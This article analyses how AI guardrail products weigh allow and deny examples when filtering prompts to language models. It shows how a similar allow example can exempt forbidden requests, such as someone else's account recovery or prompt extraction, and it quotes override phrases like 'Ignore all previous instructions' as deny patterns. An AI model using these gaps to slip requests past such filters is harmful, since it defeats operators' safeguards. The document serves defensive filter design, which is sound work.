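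Prompt Guard could have a larger gap than the running example suggests. In that example, D(x) stands for a match with one stored sentence, but Pangea says a prompt that matches the Benign Prompts list is considered benign, apparently regardless of what the analyzers found. Read literally, this means a benign example cancels every analyzer's detections, including detections of attacks that resemble no stored deny example.

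### How large the exempted region can be

The exempted region is the set of texts that an allow example lets through and the filter would otherwise block. In the running example, these are the texts that match both A and D. Such texts are possible only under certain geometric conditions.

Because cosine similarity depends only on direction, each embedding can be treated as a point on the surface of a sphere. Two points with similarity s are separated by an angle of arccos(s), which is 0 degrees when the similarity is 1 and 90 degrees when it is 0. A threshold t therefore covers a circular cap around the example, with every direction within arccos(t) of it:

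- The allow threshold of 0.80 covers everything within 36.9 degrees of A.
- The deny threshold of 0.65 covers everything within 49.5 degrees of D.

On a globe, travelling from one city to another by way of a third is never shorter than travelling directly. The same holds for these angles. If a request x lies within 36.9 degrees of A and within 49.5 degrees of D, the angle between A and D is at most 86.3 degrees. Conversely, if A and D are no more than 86.3 degrees apart, some point on the direct path between them lies in both caps. The two regions therefore overlap when

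arccos(similarity of A and D) ≤ arccos(0.80) + arccos(0.65)

Taking the cosine of both sides turns this into a condition on similarity. The right-hand side becomes 0.80 × 0.65 − 0.60 × 0.76, or about 0.06, where 0.60 and 0.76 are the sines of the two angles. Any allow example and deny example therefore have overlapping regions if their similarity is above about 0.06.

That is a very low bar, because most of the embedding models Cao tested gave even nearly unrelated sentences scores of at least 0.2. With these thresholds and any of those models, practically every allow example would overlap with practically every deny example, even on different subjects. Higher thresholds do not necessarily help if the model gives every pair a high score. The E5 models' scores for nearly unrelated sentences began at 0.6. With an allow threshold of 0.95 and a deny threshold of 0.90, the regions would still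 overlap for any pair of examples with a similarity above about 0.72.

The overlap can also include texts that are very close to the deny example. The point in A's region nearest to D lies on the direct path between them, 36.9 degrees from A. If s is the similarity of A and D, and t is the allow threshold, the highest deny score that an exempt request can have is

t × s + √(1 − t²) × √(1 − s²)

as long as s is below t. For three allow thresholds, with the deny threshold kept at 0.65, the formula gives these values:

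| Similarity of A and D | Allow threshold 0.80 | Allow threshold 0.83 | Allow threshold 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | no overlap | no overlap | no overlap |
| 0.20 | 0.748 | 0.712 | no overlap |
| 0.40 | 0.870 | 0.843 | 0.666 |
| 0.60 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.820 |
| 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.947 |

The bottom row is the most worrying because a user could submit the deny example word for word and the filter would let it through. If A and D have a similarity of at least 0.80 and the allow threshold is 0.80, then D matches A. This is plausible because operators write allow examples for legitimate requests that resemble a deny example, and even a sentence and its negation can score above 0.80. An operator can check for this before saving a new allow example by computing the example's similarity to every deny example.

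A safer rule would let allow examples override only weak deny matches. If an allow example could cancel only deny scores below 0.70, R1 would pass at 0.68 and R3 would stay blocked at 0.72. Adding a newly discovered attack as a deny example would again block its exact wording, which would score 1. Pangea describes no such limit, and a limit would not separate every pair of requests as clearly as it does in this invented example.

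All these calculations concern directions, most of which probably correspond to no sentence that anyone would write. The overlap shows that a gap is possible, but it does not show that real requests fall into it. The point halfway between "how do I get back into my own locked account" and an unrelated deny example about weapons may not correspond to any sentence. When the two examples share a subject, requests between them are much easier to think of, and R3 is one of them.

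The geometric size of a region is not a useful guide to the risk either, because texts are not spread evenly over the sphere. With 384 numbers per embedding, as in Reflex-Guard, raising the allow threshold from 0.80 to 0.83 shrinks the cap around A to less than a trillionth of its former area. But the smaller cap still contains R1, at 0.84, and any forbidden requests that score as high. Only a test on real traffic can show how many forbidden requests an allow example admits.

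### What a stricter allow threshold costs

Raising the allow threshold to 0.83 gives all four requests in the running example the right result. R1 scores 0.84 against A and still passes, while R3 scores 0.82 and is blocked again. The change doesn't affect R2 or R4.

Raising the threshold to 0.83 also means that A covers fewer ways of asking the same thing. Suppose another customer writes that a new phone no longer shows the login codes, and this request scores 0.70 against D and 0.81 against A. The allow example corrects this false positive at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.83. API7's test of deny examples suggests that this could be common, because most of the embedding models missed the majority of requests with the same goal but unrelated wording. Legitimate users vary their wording just as much.

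The operator can compensate by storing more allow examples at the stricter threshold, including one about login codes and a new phone. Several small regions can fit the legitimate requests more closely than one large region, and may exclude some of the forbidden requests between them. This takes more work, and each new example may overlap with the deny list. Lakera Guard takes this to an extreme by exempting only nearly identical text.

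No threshold will work if a forbidden request is closer to the allow example than a legitimate request is. If R3 had scored 0.86 against A, every threshold that let R1 through would also have let R3 through. Cao's comparison of negations with paraphrases suggests that such reversals are fairly common. Even when the legitimate request scores higher, the gap may be too narrow to rely on. The scores for R1 and R3 differ by only 0.02, far less than the typical shift in the best cutoff that Frias measured, so a threshold chosen to separate them could fail on another pair.

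Rewording the allow example may therefore help more than fine-tuning the threshold. "The reset link for my account never arrived" describes a specific problem a legitimate user has, and it should be less similar to D than "how do I get back into my own locked account". It would cover fewer legitimate requests, but someone trying to get into another person's account would have less reason to write something close to it.

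### Requests with legitimate and forbidden content

A single prompt can contain both a legitimate question and a forbidden request. Pangea's *Prompt Guard APIs* includes a sample prompt that asks when security software can do more harm than good, then asks for a program to disable it. In the sample response, one analyzer flags the prompt as malicious with a confidence of 0.72. The first question alone would be unremarkable in an IT department, so an operator might reasonably store something like it as a benign example.

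A single embedding reflects both parts of a mixed request, so it can be close enough to match both an allow example and a deny example. Under the override rule, the allow match can then exempt the whole request, including the forbidden part.

This can happen more easily with long inputs. Prompt Guard accepts up to 20 KiB of text, which is several thousand words in English, and can analyse retrieved documents as well as user messages. Pangea does not say whether it compares the example lists with the whole input, each message or some smaller part. An operator who wrote a benign example for one-line questions may not want it to exempt a long document because one passage resembles it.

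A filter can reduce the problem by scoring the parts of a request separately and letting an allow match cancel only the detection in the part that matched. A legitimate opening question would then not exempt the request that follows it. This requires more comparisons, and a forbidden request spread over several parts could look harmless in each of them. The filter could also withhold the exemption from inputs much longer than the stored example.

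Operators should log the requests that benign examples let through. Prompt Guard has separate logging settings for requests it identifies as malicious and requests it identifies as benign. A request that matches the Benign Prompts list gets a benign verdict, so an operator who logs only malicious requests to save space would have no record of it.

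## Lakera Guard: exceptions for nearly identical text

Lakera Guard also lets an allow example cancel a block, but only for text that is nearly identical to the example. This is safer than a similarity-based exception, which can exempt many differently worded requests, including R3, but it helps far fewer legitimate users.

Lakera Guard detects prompt attacks, harmful content, personal data and suspicious links. Lakera, a Zurich company, developed it. Check Point (2025), a larger security company, announced on 16 September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera, and *Check Point completes acquisition of Lakera to secure the world's AI transformation* reports that the deal has closed. Check Point now sells the product as AI Guardrails, although a Check Point (2026) privacy data sheet still gives the old name in brackets.

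### Why the two lists match differently

Lakera (2025) introduced allow and deny lists for operators in April 2025. According to Lakera's *Allow and Deny Lists*, both use "fuzzy" matching, which usually means comparing characters while tolerating small differences such as a typing error. The lists differ in how much of the text has to match:

- An allow entry must match nearly all of the content, so Lakera tells operators to enter the whole prompt.
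- A deny entry can match any part of the content, so Lakera tells operators to enter only the part that causes the problem.

In an example from Check Point's *Configuring policies in Self-hosted AI Guardrails*, the deny list contains four soft drinks, including "fanta", and the allow list contains one joke, "That mineral water was fanta-stic!" The joke includes a denied word but passes because the whole sentence is on the allow list.

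Partial matching suits a deny list because a forbidden request is still forbidden when someone surrounds it with harmless text. If allow entries could also match part of a message, the joke would exempt every message that contained it, including messages that also contained a forbidden request. When an allow entry has to match the whole message, a substantial addition breaks the match, so the exception no longer applies.

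Partial matching can also cause false positives. The sample deny list would presumably flag a customer who called the service "fantastic", because the word begins with "fanta". The operator could replace the deny entry with a custom detector, which Lakera recommends for permanent blocks. Check Point's sample pattern for such a detector matches only whole words.

Neither company says how close "nearly exact" is, and operators have no similarity threshold to adjust. A common way to compare two texts is to count the single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. This count is the edit distance, and it gives a similarity score:

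similarity = 1 − edit distance / length of the longer text

Suppose, for illustration, that the product used this score and required at least 0.90. A request that repeats an entry of n characters and adds m more has a similarity of n / (n + m), so the addition can be at most one-ninth as long as the entry. A 45-character entry allows 5 more characters, about one short word, while an 1,800-character entry allows 200, enough for a complete request. Under a proportional measure like this, whole-text matching keeps an exception small only if the entry is short.

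A few characters can also change who a request is about. Replacing "my account" with "her account" takes three edits, so in a 57-character question the altered version would score about 0.95 and still match. Character matching is safer than embeddings because so few texts are close enough to match, but it is no better at recognising purpose.

The real matching may be looser than this. In June, Lakera's *Changelog* (2025) announced an improved allow list that "generalizes beyond fuzzy matching", without explaining how. An operator can test how loose the matching is by adding a harmless prompt that the product flags to the allow list, then submitting paraphrases of it.

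### What an allow entry overrides

Allow entries take precedence over deny entries, and deny entries take precedence over the product's own detectors. Write N(x) for "x nearly matches a whole allow entry", S(x) for "x contains a close match for a deny entry" and F(x) for "a detector flags x". The rule is then:

block x if (S(x) or F(x)) and not N(x)

Lakera Guard follows the same override rule, but its test for an allow match is much narrower. Lakera also states that content on both lists passes, which Pangea does not specify. As before, adding a deny entry cannot block content that an allow entry lets through.

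An allow match cancels every detection, not only the mistaken one. Suppose the prompt-attack detector wrongly flags a long standard message that contains a customer's email address. Adding the message as an allow example also cancels any detection of personal data in it, and the same message with another customer's address might match too. Speakeasy, another vendor of AI guardrails, offers a narrower exception. According to its *Exclusion Rules*, an operator can exempt a particular email address from the rule that detects email addresses and leave the other rules in force.

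Lakera's exceptions can also apply to more than one application. Each application or component has a project, and each project uses one policy, but several projects can share a policy. An application that needs its own exceptions should therefore have its own policy.

Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* recommends screening the user's message and the model's answer in a single call, but Lakera's description of the lists does not specify whether a match on the message also exempts the answer. In the self-hosted version, operators can apply a detector to user messages only. The allow list is configured as a detector, so this setting should keep the answer under normal screening.

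### The running example

Suppose that the product's detectors flag R1, R2 and R3, as deny example D did, and that allow matching works as documented. The table compares Lakera's rule with the similarity-based override, using the earlier allow threshold of 0.80.

| Request | Similarity override, A listed | Near-exact override, A listed | Near-exact override, R1 listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1: forgotten password | passed | blocked | passed |
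| R1 in different words | passed if it scores at least 0.80 against A | blocked | blocked |
| R2: ex-partner's account | blocked | blocked | blocked |
| R3: forbidden request presented as recovery | passed | blocked | blocked |
| R4: translation | passed | passed | passed |

Storing A does not exempt R1, because the user did not write "how do I get back into my own locked account". The operator has to list R1 itself. R3 then stays blocked unless its text is nearly the same as R1's, however close the two are in meaning.

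The operator can also see fairly clearly what is permitted, unlike with a similarity-based exception. A short entry permits only its own text and a few small variations, so a colleague can review it in seconds.

Because each exception covers only nearly identical text, the list hardly helps with requests that people write in their own words. If ten customers describe a forgotten password in ten different ways, the operator needs about ten entries, and the eleventh customer will probably still be blocked. The list works much better for text that recurs unchanged, such as a suggested question that users click or a prompt that a scheduled job sends every night.

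According to Check Point's *AI Guardrails Dashboard*, the logs replace names, email addresses and other personal data with placeholders. An exception copied from the logs may therefore fail to match the blocked prompt as the user sent it.

### Prompt templates

Many applications insert the user's text into a template of fixed instructions. If the application sends the completed template as a user message, the instructions can look like an attack. Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint* says the most common attack pattern is to add text that resembles system instructions, so genuine instructions in the wrong place are likely to trigger the detectors. One template can then cause a false positive on nearly every request, which makes an allow entry very tempting.

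Near-exact matching handles templates badly. Suppose the fixed instructions are 900 characters long and the operator lists one completed template containing 100 characters of user text. With the same illustrative score and threshold of 0.90, the result depends mainly on the length of the next user's text:

| User text in the new request | Similarity to the listed entry | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100 characters | at least 0.90, whatever the user writes | exempt |
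| 300 characters | between 0.75 and 0.83 | not exempt |
| 600 characters | between 0.60 and 0.67 | not exempt |

The exception lets through a forbidden request of 100 characters because the fixed instructions make up nine-tenths of the text, but it doesn't cover a harmless question of 300 characters. Allowing partial matches on the fixed instructions would exempt the longer question, along with anything else users entered in its place. Lakera asks customers to consult the company before using allow lists for templates.

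Separating the fixed instructions from the user's text works better. Check Point tells developers to send the instructions as a system message, which the product treats as trusted and does not screen, and to send the user's text on its own. The detectors then examine only the user's text, so the template needs no exception. The developer must keep user text out of the system message, because the detectors would not screen it there.

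A gateway that receives only completed prompts may be unable to separate the known instructions from the user's text. Check Point then suggests removing known instructions before screening, listing trusted instruction patterns in the policy, or having its staff adjust the detectors. Listing patterns is hard to reconcile with the warnings about templates and the advice to keep exceptions temporary. Removing the known instructions is safer because the user's text still goes through every detector.

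### Temporary exceptions or a better detector

Lakera recommends using an allow entry only as a temporary fix. The operator adds the misclassified prompt, reports it to Lakera, and removes the entry once an updated model classifies the prompt correctly. Lakera warns in its documentation that careless overrides create security loopholes, but in its marketing it promises that allow lists and separate policies for each project reduce false positives "without weakening protection". That promise is close to true when the allowed text is a short, fixed sentence, but not when it is a long template.

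Retraining has a large advantage over an exception because it can correct errors on paraphrases nobody has listed. It also leaves the detectors switched on. Check Point's *AI Guardrails* says the company updates its detectors daily, partly to reduce false positives, and can fine-tune them on a customer's data. The integration guide suggests about 6,000 representative examples for fine-tuning. Check Point claims that customers typically see a false-positive rate below 0.5% after such tuning at production scale, but gives no test data. Even at 0.5%, an application with 100,000 legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 500 of them, far too many to list by hand unless the same texts kept recurring.

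But reporting a false positive to a vendor does not guarantee a correction. *False Positive Reports*, from the security company Netskope, shows that a report can be accepted, rejected or marked as needing an improvement to the detection engine. In Future AGI's *Guardrail fires on the wrong requests*, marking a block as a false positive records the opinion but does not change the check. Affected users still need an answer in the meantime, which is a good reason to have exceptions.

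Some exceptions should also be permanent. Speakeasy lists shared test accounts, samples from documentation and internal identifiers that only look sensitive. A vendor's general model has no information about which accounts a company uses for testing, and it would make no sense to train every customer's detector to ignore them. The operator knows which accounts these are and can specify them precisely.

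Google offers both remedies in Model Armor, its service for screening prompts and responses. Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists an update on 18 September 2026 that addressed reported false positives. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* list a preview version ten days later that lets operators set exclusion rules for their own applications, based on words, phrases and text patterns.

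Lakera's advice is sound when the detector has misunderstood an ordinary request. R1 is such a case, because people everywhere forget passwords and would benefit from a better detector. A permanent exception makes more sense for a fixed text that is harmless for a reason only the operator knows. Common phrases make poor exceptions in either case. In January 2026, Lakera removed common phrases from a "whitelist" to improve detection accuracy (Lakera, 2026). It is unclear from the note whether Lakera or its customers maintained that list, but the change suggests that the phrases had been causing the detector to miss prompts it should have flagged.

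Before adding an exception, an operator should check the sensitivity setting. Check Point's *Policies* explains that the default policy runs all of the company's managed detectors at the strictest of four levels and needs adjusting to avoid many false positives. A more lenient level may let through a whole group of legitimate requests, but it usually misses more attacks too.

Temporary exceptions easily become permanent because the self-hosted format has no way to make them expire. Each entry is a line of text with no field for a reason, an owner or an end date, and the self-hosted software keeps no history of policy changes, so the operator has to record these details elsewhere. To check whether an entry is still needed, the operator can screen the listed prompt again under a copy of the policy that has no allow list. If no detector flags the prompt, the operator can remove the entry.

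## vLLM Semantic Router: weighing benign examples against attack examples

vLLM Semantic Router is open-source software that chooses which of several language models should answer each request. It can also block a request before any model receives it. One of its checks, the contrastive check, applies the margin rule, which weighs a message's similarity to the deny examples against its similarity to the allow examples. A match with an allow example does not settle the verdict, as it does in Prompt Guard or Lakera Guard.

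Under this rule, storing A would release R1 without the operator having to choose an allow threshold. Storing A would also release R3, but the operator could block R3 again by adding a deny example, which is impossible under the override rule.

### How the router computes the score

The developers built the check to catch jailbreaks, so they call the deny examples "jailbreak patterns" and the allow examples "benign patterns". Nothing in the calculation is specific to jailbreaks, and an operator could store examples on other subjects. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *vLLM Semantic Router*, describe these steps:

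1. When the router starts, it computes the embedding of every stored example.
2. When a message arrives, the router computes its embedding and compares it with all the stored ones.
3. The router takes the highest similarity to any deny example and subtracts the highest similarity to any allow example.
4. The check triggers if the result is at least 0.10, the default threshold.

For a message m, with d standing for a deny example and a for an allow example, the score is:

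score(m) = max cos(e(m), e(d)) − max cos(e(m), e(a))

A positive score means m is closer to a deny example than to any allow example. The router prepares the stored embeddings in advance, so each new message needs only one embedding and some quick arithmetic. Research detectors use related contrasts, such as the one in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025).

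The subtraction makes the threshold only partly robust across embedding models, although Liu and colleagues claim that it makes it robust. If one model scores every pair 0.3 higher than another, the subtraction removes the difference. But if a model's scores also fall within a narrower range, the result of the subtraction is smaller. In Cao's test, most models spread nearly unrelated pairs over a range of 0.6, and the E5 models over a range of 0.4. If E5 compressed all similarities in that ratio, a score of 0.12 would become 0.08 and the check would no longer trigger. An operator who changes the embedding model should therefore retest the threshold.

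The formula has not changed since vLLM added the contrastive check in version 0.2. Version 0.1 had only a trained classifier, which vLLM Semantic Router's *Jailbreak Protection* describes. Version 0.3 came out on 5 June, and its release post (vLLM, 2026) announces a new configuration layout and scanning of earlier user messages, but no new way of scoring them. The June 2026 revision of the technical report by Liu and colleagues gives the formula and default above. In July, vLLM's *Beyond a Single Model* (2026) still listed version 0.3 as the newest of three major releases.

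The sample configuration in vLLM Semantic Router's newer documentation, *Jailbreak Signal*, uses a method named "hybrid" with a threshold of 0.8, but the documentation doesn't explain how the method combines its scores. The 0.8 is probably not a difference between a prompt's similarity to deny examples and its similarity to allow examples, because even an exact copy of a deny example would reach that difference only if its similarity to every allow example were 0.2 or less. A threshold that suits one method may therefore not suit the other.

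### What happens to earlier messages

By default, the router scores only the newest user message. An operator can set it to score every user message in the conversation and keep the highest score. The application sends the whole history with each request, so the router can do this without keeping its own record of the conversation.

This setting does not catch gradual escalation when every message scores below the threshold, although Liu and colleagues present it as a defence against that. If five messages each score 0.08, the highest score is also 0.08, and the conversation passes at a threshold of 0.10. At least one message has to reach the threshold on its own, and if the same check was already running when that message arrived, it would have triggered then. The setting therefore mainly keeps a conversation blocked after a bad message and catches bad messages in a history that the router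 has not screened before.

Liu and colleagues argue that an attacker must include at least one clearly adversarial message. Sun (2026) gives a reason to doubt this, noting that the steps of a divided attack can have almost no embedding similarity to one another. The router's developers also note in vLLM's *research* (2026), a July proposal for further work, that the router has no production feature that accumulates risk over a session.

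As in AISIX, scoring the history can cause later requests to be blocked too if the application keeps a wrongly blocked message in the conversation. The application may not detect the block, because the router returns its refusal in the same format as an ordinary model answer. An allow example that brings the message below the threshold also unblocks the rest of the conversation, unless another message still scores too high.

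### The margin rule applied to the four requests

With D as the only deny example and A as the only allow example, the four requests get these scores:

| Request | Similarity to D | Similarity to A | Score | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold −0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1: forgotten password | 0.68 | 0.84 | −0.16 | passed | passed |
| R2: ex-partner's account | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | blocked | blocked |
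| R3: forbidden request presented as recovery | 0.72 | 0.82 | −0.10 | passed | blocked |
| R4: translation | 0.10 | 0.12 | −0.02 | passed | blocked |

At the default threshold, the verdicts are the same as under the override rule with an allow threshold of 0.80. The false positive on R1 is gone, but R3 gets through.

No positive threshold would stop R3, because it is closer to A than to D. vLLM Semantic Router's Chinese documentation for the check, *Jailbreak 防护*, describes 0.05 as more sensitive and 0.20 as more conservative, but gives no error rates for either. Lowering the threshold to 0.05 would change none of the four verdicts, while raising it to 0.20 would also let R2 through.

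A threshold of −0.12 separates R1 from R3 but blocks R4, the translation request. R4 is unrelated to either example, so both similarities are low and their difference is close to zero. Any threshold well below zero blocks such requests, so the filter admits only messages that are clearly closer to an allow example than to a deny example and behaves much like a restricting rule.

The router uses the same subtraction to estimate how difficult a request is, by comparing it with hard and easy examples. It labels requests that score near zero "medium", a middle category the jailbreak check doesn't have.

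A second condition would solve the problem with R4. The filter would block a request only if its similarity to D is at least 0.65 and its score is at least −0.12. R1 and R4 would then pass, and R2 and R3 would stay blocked. The router has a separate signal that compares a request with reference texts, and operators can join signals with AND, OR and NOT, so they could build this rule if the contrastive check accepts a negative threshold.

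The subtraction makes R1 and R3 somewhat easier to tell apart. Their similarities to A differ by 0.02, but their scores differ by 0.06 because R3 is also closer to D. The 0.06 gap is still small compared with the shifts in the best cutoff that Frias measured.

The same signals can reproduce the other two decision rules. If one signal detects deny matches and another detects allow matches, "deny or not allow" is the restricting rule and "deny and not allow" is the override rule. Someone who takes over an existing configuration has to read the formula to learn what its allow examples do.

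### Why a new allow example can only unblock requests

Write s_D(m) for the highest similarity of a message to any deny example and s_A(m) for its highest similarity to any allow example. If the operator adds an allow example b, the second value becomes:

max(s_A(m), cos(e(m), e(b)))

This maximum is at least s_A(m), and s_D(m) stays the same, so no message scores higher than before. The highest score in a conversation therefore cannot rise either.

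At a fixed threshold, any request that passed before an allow example was added will still pass, because its score stays below the threshold. A request that was blocked may drop below the threshold and pass. Adding an allow example can therefore remove false positives and add false negatives, but it cannot add false positives or remove false negatives. It has no effect if every message is at least as close to some existing example.

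The proof relies on the router taking the highest similarity. If the router instead subtracted the average similarity to all allow examples, adding an allow example could cause the router to block a request. For a request with a similarity of 0.80 to the only allow example, adding an unrelated example with a similarity of 0.10 would lower the average from 0.80 to 0.45 and raise the request's score by 0.35.

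The guarantee also depends on the operator changing nothing else. An operator who adds allow examples, sees more attacks get through and then lowers the threshold may create new false positives.

Conversely, adding a deny example can only add blocks. An operator can therefore block R3 by storing its text as a deny example. R3's highest deny similarity then becomes 1, and its score becomes 1 − 0.82, or 0.18, so the router blocks it. The router still allows R1 unless R1's similarity to the new deny example is at least 0.94.

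### How close a released request can be to a deny example

Rearranging the margin rule shows how similar a blocked message must be to a new allow example b before the router releases it. At the default threshold, the condition is:

cos(e(m), e(b)) > s_D(m) − 0.10

The closer a message is to a deny example, the more similar it must be to the allow example, A, to pass. That similarity must exceed 0.58 for R1, 0.62 for R3 and 0.70 for R2. R2 stays blocked because its similarity to A is only 0.64.

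An exact copy of a deny example passes only if its similarity to an allow example is above 0.90. Some harmless sentences are that close. In one of the models Cao tested, a sentence and its negation had a similarity of 0.94. If an operator using that model stored the harmless negation of a deny example as an allow example, then at that similarity a prompt copying the deny example would score 0.06 and pass.

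The geometry from the Pangea example gives the limit for other pairs. If s is the similarity between A and D, and t is the margin threshold, the highest similarity to D that a released message can approach is:

cos(½ × arccos(s) − arcsin(t / √(2 − 2s)))

as long as s is at most 1 − t. For a margin threshold of 0.10, the values compare with the override rule as follows:

| Similarity of A and D | Override rule, allow threshold 0.80 | Margin rule, threshold 0.10 |
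|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.748 | 0.822 |
| 0.40 | 0.870 | 0.883 |
| 0.60 | 0.960 | 0.939 |
| 0.80 | 1.000 | 0.987 |

The margin rule is stricter when the two examples are close together, as they usually are when an operator writes an allow example to fix a false positive. It is more permissive when they are far apart, because it has no minimum allow similarity. A message that scores 0.75 against D and 0.66 against A would pass under the margin rule, even though 0.66 is below an allow threshold of 0.80.

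### Generic examples and examples near the boundary

The Chinese documentation suggests five allow examples: asking about the weather, writing a professional email, explaining sorting algorithms, translating a paragraph into French and following good API practice. None of them resembles an attack, but they are useful as a baseline for ordinary traffic.

If the router had no allow examples and treated the missing similarity as zero, the score would be the similarity to the nearest deny example. R4 would score 0.10 and trigger the check. With an embedding model that gives even unrelated sentences a similarity of 0.2 or more, nearly every request would reach the threshold. A stored translation request keeps R4 from triggering the check, and the other generic examples do the same for requests on their own subjects.

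The generic examples do little for R1. If its highest similarity to any of them is 0.20, its score is 0.68 − 0.20 = 0.48, far above the threshold. Adding a hundred more examples about cooking and travel would hardly change that, because only the nearest allow example counts and none of them would be close to R1. The same applies to a programmer's question about whether to ignore a warning, the kind of harmless prompt that Li and Liu used in their test. It shares a word with the deny example "Ignore all previous instructions" but has almost nothing in common with a question about the weather.

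An allow example helps such users only if it is close to requests that the deny examples would otherwise block. The sample in *Jailbreak Signal* comes closer, listing "explain the policy" and "summarize the safety rules" as benign patterns and "reveal the hidden prompt" as a jailbreak pattern. An employee who wants a summary of the company's published safety rules might well benefit.

An allow example might also help someone trying to extract confidential instructions, because that person's request shares a subject with the benign one. An allow example is useful only if it is similar to requests the filter blocks, but it may then let through other similar requests, so the operator has to accept some of this risk to benefit from it.

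Operators can limit the risk by writing examples in pairs. For instance, they could pair A with a deny example about recovering an ex-partner's account. The filter would then classify a request that falls between the two by which example it resembles more. This works best when the two examples differ in something concrete, such as whose account it is or what went wrong.

Messages that mix harmless text with an attack are a weakness here too, as under the override rule. The harmless part can lower the score by raising the message's similarity to an allow example and by reducing its similarity to a deny example.

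To reduce false positives, the documentation recommends raising the threshold, using separate rules for different subjects and being more lenient with technical content such as code. This advice doesn't mention allow examples. The documentation also describes the lower threshold of 0.05 as useful when the deny examples are very close to normal traffic. That setting would catch more attacks that resemble normal requests, but it would also block more normal requests. Adding allow examples taken from normal traffic would be a more targeted way to reduce these false positives.

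### Combining the check with a trained classifier

The documentation recommends running the contrastive check alongside a trained classifier based on BERT, a fairly small language model. The classifier labels a message as benign, injection or jailbreak and outputs a confidence score. In the recommended configuration, the router blocks a request if either check flags it.

Write C(x) for "the classifier flags x with a confidence of at least 0.65" and M(x) for "the contrastive score of x is at least 0.10". The rule is:

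block x if C(x) or M(x)

An allow example affects only M(x). If the classifier flags R3, the router still blocks R3 even though it resembles A. So if the classifier alone would miss 10% of attacks, the combination misses at most 10%, however badly the operator chooses the allow examples.

The limit works only as well as the classifier, which screens for injections and jailbreaks. R2 is an ordinary request for something the operator has forbidden. It doesn't try to override the model's instructions, so the classifier might pass it. An operator who uses the contrastive check for subjects such as account theft should therefore not rely on the classifier to catch what an allow example lets through.

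The same independence means that allow examples cannot correct the classifier's false positives. If the classifier flags R1, the request stays blocked even if A is stored. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks 2% of legitimate requests and the contrastive check wrongly blocks 3%. Together they wrongly block between 3% and 5%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. Perfect allow examples could reduce this only to 2%.

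Adding the contrastive check with OR can only add blocks, so it would not help an operator whose only problem is the classifier's false positives. The documentation recommends the check for missed attacks, which is consistent with this.

Raising the classifier's threshold reduces its false positives. Liu and colleagues suggest 0.65 for a public chatbot and 0.9 for an internal tool where wrongful blocks are the greater concern. One sample in the documentation labels a threshold of 0.5 "relaxed" and 0.9 "strict", but the classifier triggers when its confidence reaches the threshold, so 0.9 blocks fewer requests. The version 0.1 documentation also advises operators with many false positives to lower the threshold. The newer page corrects this advice but keeps the misleading labels.

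The version 0.1 documentation also suggests adding benign examples to the classifier's training data. This could help with requests that no stored example resembles, but it lacks the one-way guarantee. Retraining changes the whole classifier, so it can change the verdict on any request and may create new false positives.

Operators can also join the two checks with AND so that allow examples can override the classifier. The router then blocks a request only if both checks trigger, so storing A lets R1 through even if the classifier flags it. A serious drawback is that an attack also gets through if either check misses it.

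A compromise would let the allow examples cancel only the less confident detections:

block x if the classifier's confidence is at least 0.90, or if C(x) and M(x)

The router supports several classifier rules with different thresholds, so an operator could write this policy without changing any code. It would stop a careless allow example from overriding a clear detection. It would not help legitimate users whose requests the classifier flags with high confidence, and Shire and Kim's results suggest there may be many such users.

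## Glean, Prisma AIRS and Amazon Bedrock: examples attached to a described topic

Glean, Palo Alto Networks and Amazon Web Services (AWS) have operators write a description of a topic, then add examples that illustrate it. The filters that compare embeddings, such as vLLM Semantic Router, treat each stored example separately. An operator can store A but cannot specify that it stands for people recovering their own accounts.

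A description can state a distinction that similarity scores capture poorly, such as whose account a user wants to enter. It might therefore help separate R1, the forgotten password, from R3, the forbidden request presented as account recovery. However, the vendors disclose little about how their systems use descriptions and examples, and the available advice on writing exceptions is contradictory.

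### Safe and unsafe activities in Glean

Glean sells an AI assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's internal documents. Administrators can restrict subjects such as pay or disciplinary action. According to Glean's *Restricted topics*, a custom topic has these parts:

- a name of 3 to 50 characters
- a description of 10 to 900 characters, which should cover both what belongs to the topic and what doesn't
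- two to five UNSAFE activities, entered under "Detect"
- two to five SAFE activities, entered under "Exclude"

Each activity can be up to 150 characters long. UNSAFE activities are deny examples, and SAFE activities are allow examples. Allow examples are optional in the products covered in the earlier sections, but Glean requires at least two for every custom topic.

The system rates how likely a query is to reflect an intention to violate the policy. Low means the query is clearly legitimate, Medium means it is ambiguous, and High means it shows strong signs of that intention. Only a High rating counts as a violation. The administrator can have the system log the violation, hide the answer or stop the conversation.

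Glean does not name the model that assigns these ratings, but it discloses slightly more about other checks. Its *Policies and examples* describes a harmful-content policy that compares a score for each category with a calibrated threshold, and its *AI is its own best safeguard* describes a second model that checks the results of its security detectors. Restricted topics may work differently from these checks.

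Glean supplies a ready-made topic called "Compensation & Pay Discussions", which administrators can switch on but not edit. A company that wants to draw its own boundary has to write a custom topic. Suppose it wants to stop employees from finding out what their colleagues earn, but still let them ask about their own pay. It might write this:

| Part of the topic | Text |
|---|---|
| Name | Colleagues' pay |
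| Description | Requests to find out, estimate or compare what identifiable colleagues earn. The user's own pay and the published salary bands are outside this topic. |
| UNSAFE activity | Finding out what a named colleague earns |
| UNSAFE activity | Listing the salaries of everyone in a team |
| SAFE activity | Asking why one's own pay changed this month |
| SAFE activity | Looking up the published salary band for a job |

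The company could then try queries on either side of the boundary. The ratings below are the ones it would want, not results from the product.

| Query | Desired rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Why is my pay lower this month? | Low | passed |
| What is the salary band for Maria's job? | Low | passed |
| What does Maria in sales earn? | High | blocked |
| I manage Maria. What does she earn? | High, unless the company lets managers ask | blocked |

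The two middle queries both concern Maria's job and money, so their embeddings could easily be close together. The description gives the system a basis for treating them differently, because one asks for a published range and the other for an individual's salary.

If the system rated the query about the salary band Medium, the query would pass. This rule favours legitimate users, but it also lets through any forbidden query that the system finds ambiguous. Glean doesn't describe a setting that makes Medium a violation, so the administrator would have to reword the topic. The administrator may not notice the problem, because Glean describes logging only for violations.

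The last query is harder. If the company wanted managers to see the salaries of people they manage, it could add that as a SAFE activity, but any employee could then claim to be Maria's manager. Glean does not let administrators apply restricted topics to particular users or groups, so they cannot make a separate rule for managers.

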